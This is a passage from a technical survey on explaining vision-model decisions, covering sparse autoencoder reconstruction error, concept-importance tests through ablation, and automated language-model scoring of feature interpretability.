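The heat map depends on α · e(p), not on the size of e(p) itself. On ConvNeXt V2, the BatchTopK autoencoder reproduced only 85% of the variance in the activations, but accuracy fell by just 0.04 points, so the network evidently made little use of most of what was missing. On DINOv2, the same type of autoencoder reproduced 89% of the variance, but accuracy fell by about two points. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a decision an explanation misses.

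### Does the network use what people recognise?

A direction can be easy to recognise and still have no effect on the output. Fel and colleagues called this a major concern and introduced the Sobol index to address it. Removing concepts in order of this index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of an earlier gradient-based measure.

In the simplest case, the decomposition formula shows when a direction detects a concept but doesn't affect the score. In the original cat-and-car network, the channel weights are 1 and −1, so the car direction (1, 1) has the weight 1 − 1 = 0. It detects cars perfectly but contributes nothing to the cat score. In networks with more layers above, the weight describes only the effect of small changes, so larger interventions are a useful check.

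*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be testable in controlled experiments and to allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. In one such experiment, Sharma suppressed individual features of the aircraft classifier and blurred the matching image patches, then measured the change in the class scores.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE's parts on a model that writes image captions. They set to zero the parts that most supported the presence of an object, such as a cake. The object disappeared from 69% of captions, but only 56% of the other objects remained. Doing the same with the original units removed the object from just 19% of captions and left 78% of the other objects. The parts clearly influence the captions, but their effects are far from limited to single concepts.

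### Who decides what a unit means?

All these methods still need someone to say what a unit stands for. IBD takes its names from labelled images, and CRAFT's users look at image crops to work out what each unit represents. A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features, and Cirillo and colleagues point out that these may not include the concept a researcher is looking for.

Automatic scores do not yet show whether other units give better explanations than channels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted a test from work on language models. One model generates captions for small patches of each image. A language model takes the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature and generates a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. A language model then uses this hypothesis to predict the feature's activation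 on five more strongly activating images and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. A user study supported this score as a measure of interpretability.

On three vision transformers, Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders, including how sparse the features are, how much their directions overlap and how similar a feature's top images look. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another, so sparse, nearly perpendicular directions don't guarantee concepts that people understand. This fits the difficulty people had describing many autoencoder features in the pointing and describing tests. DUNE's mixed results on ConvNeXt V2, with a large gain on one measure and almost none on another, may therefore reflect the measures as much as the units.
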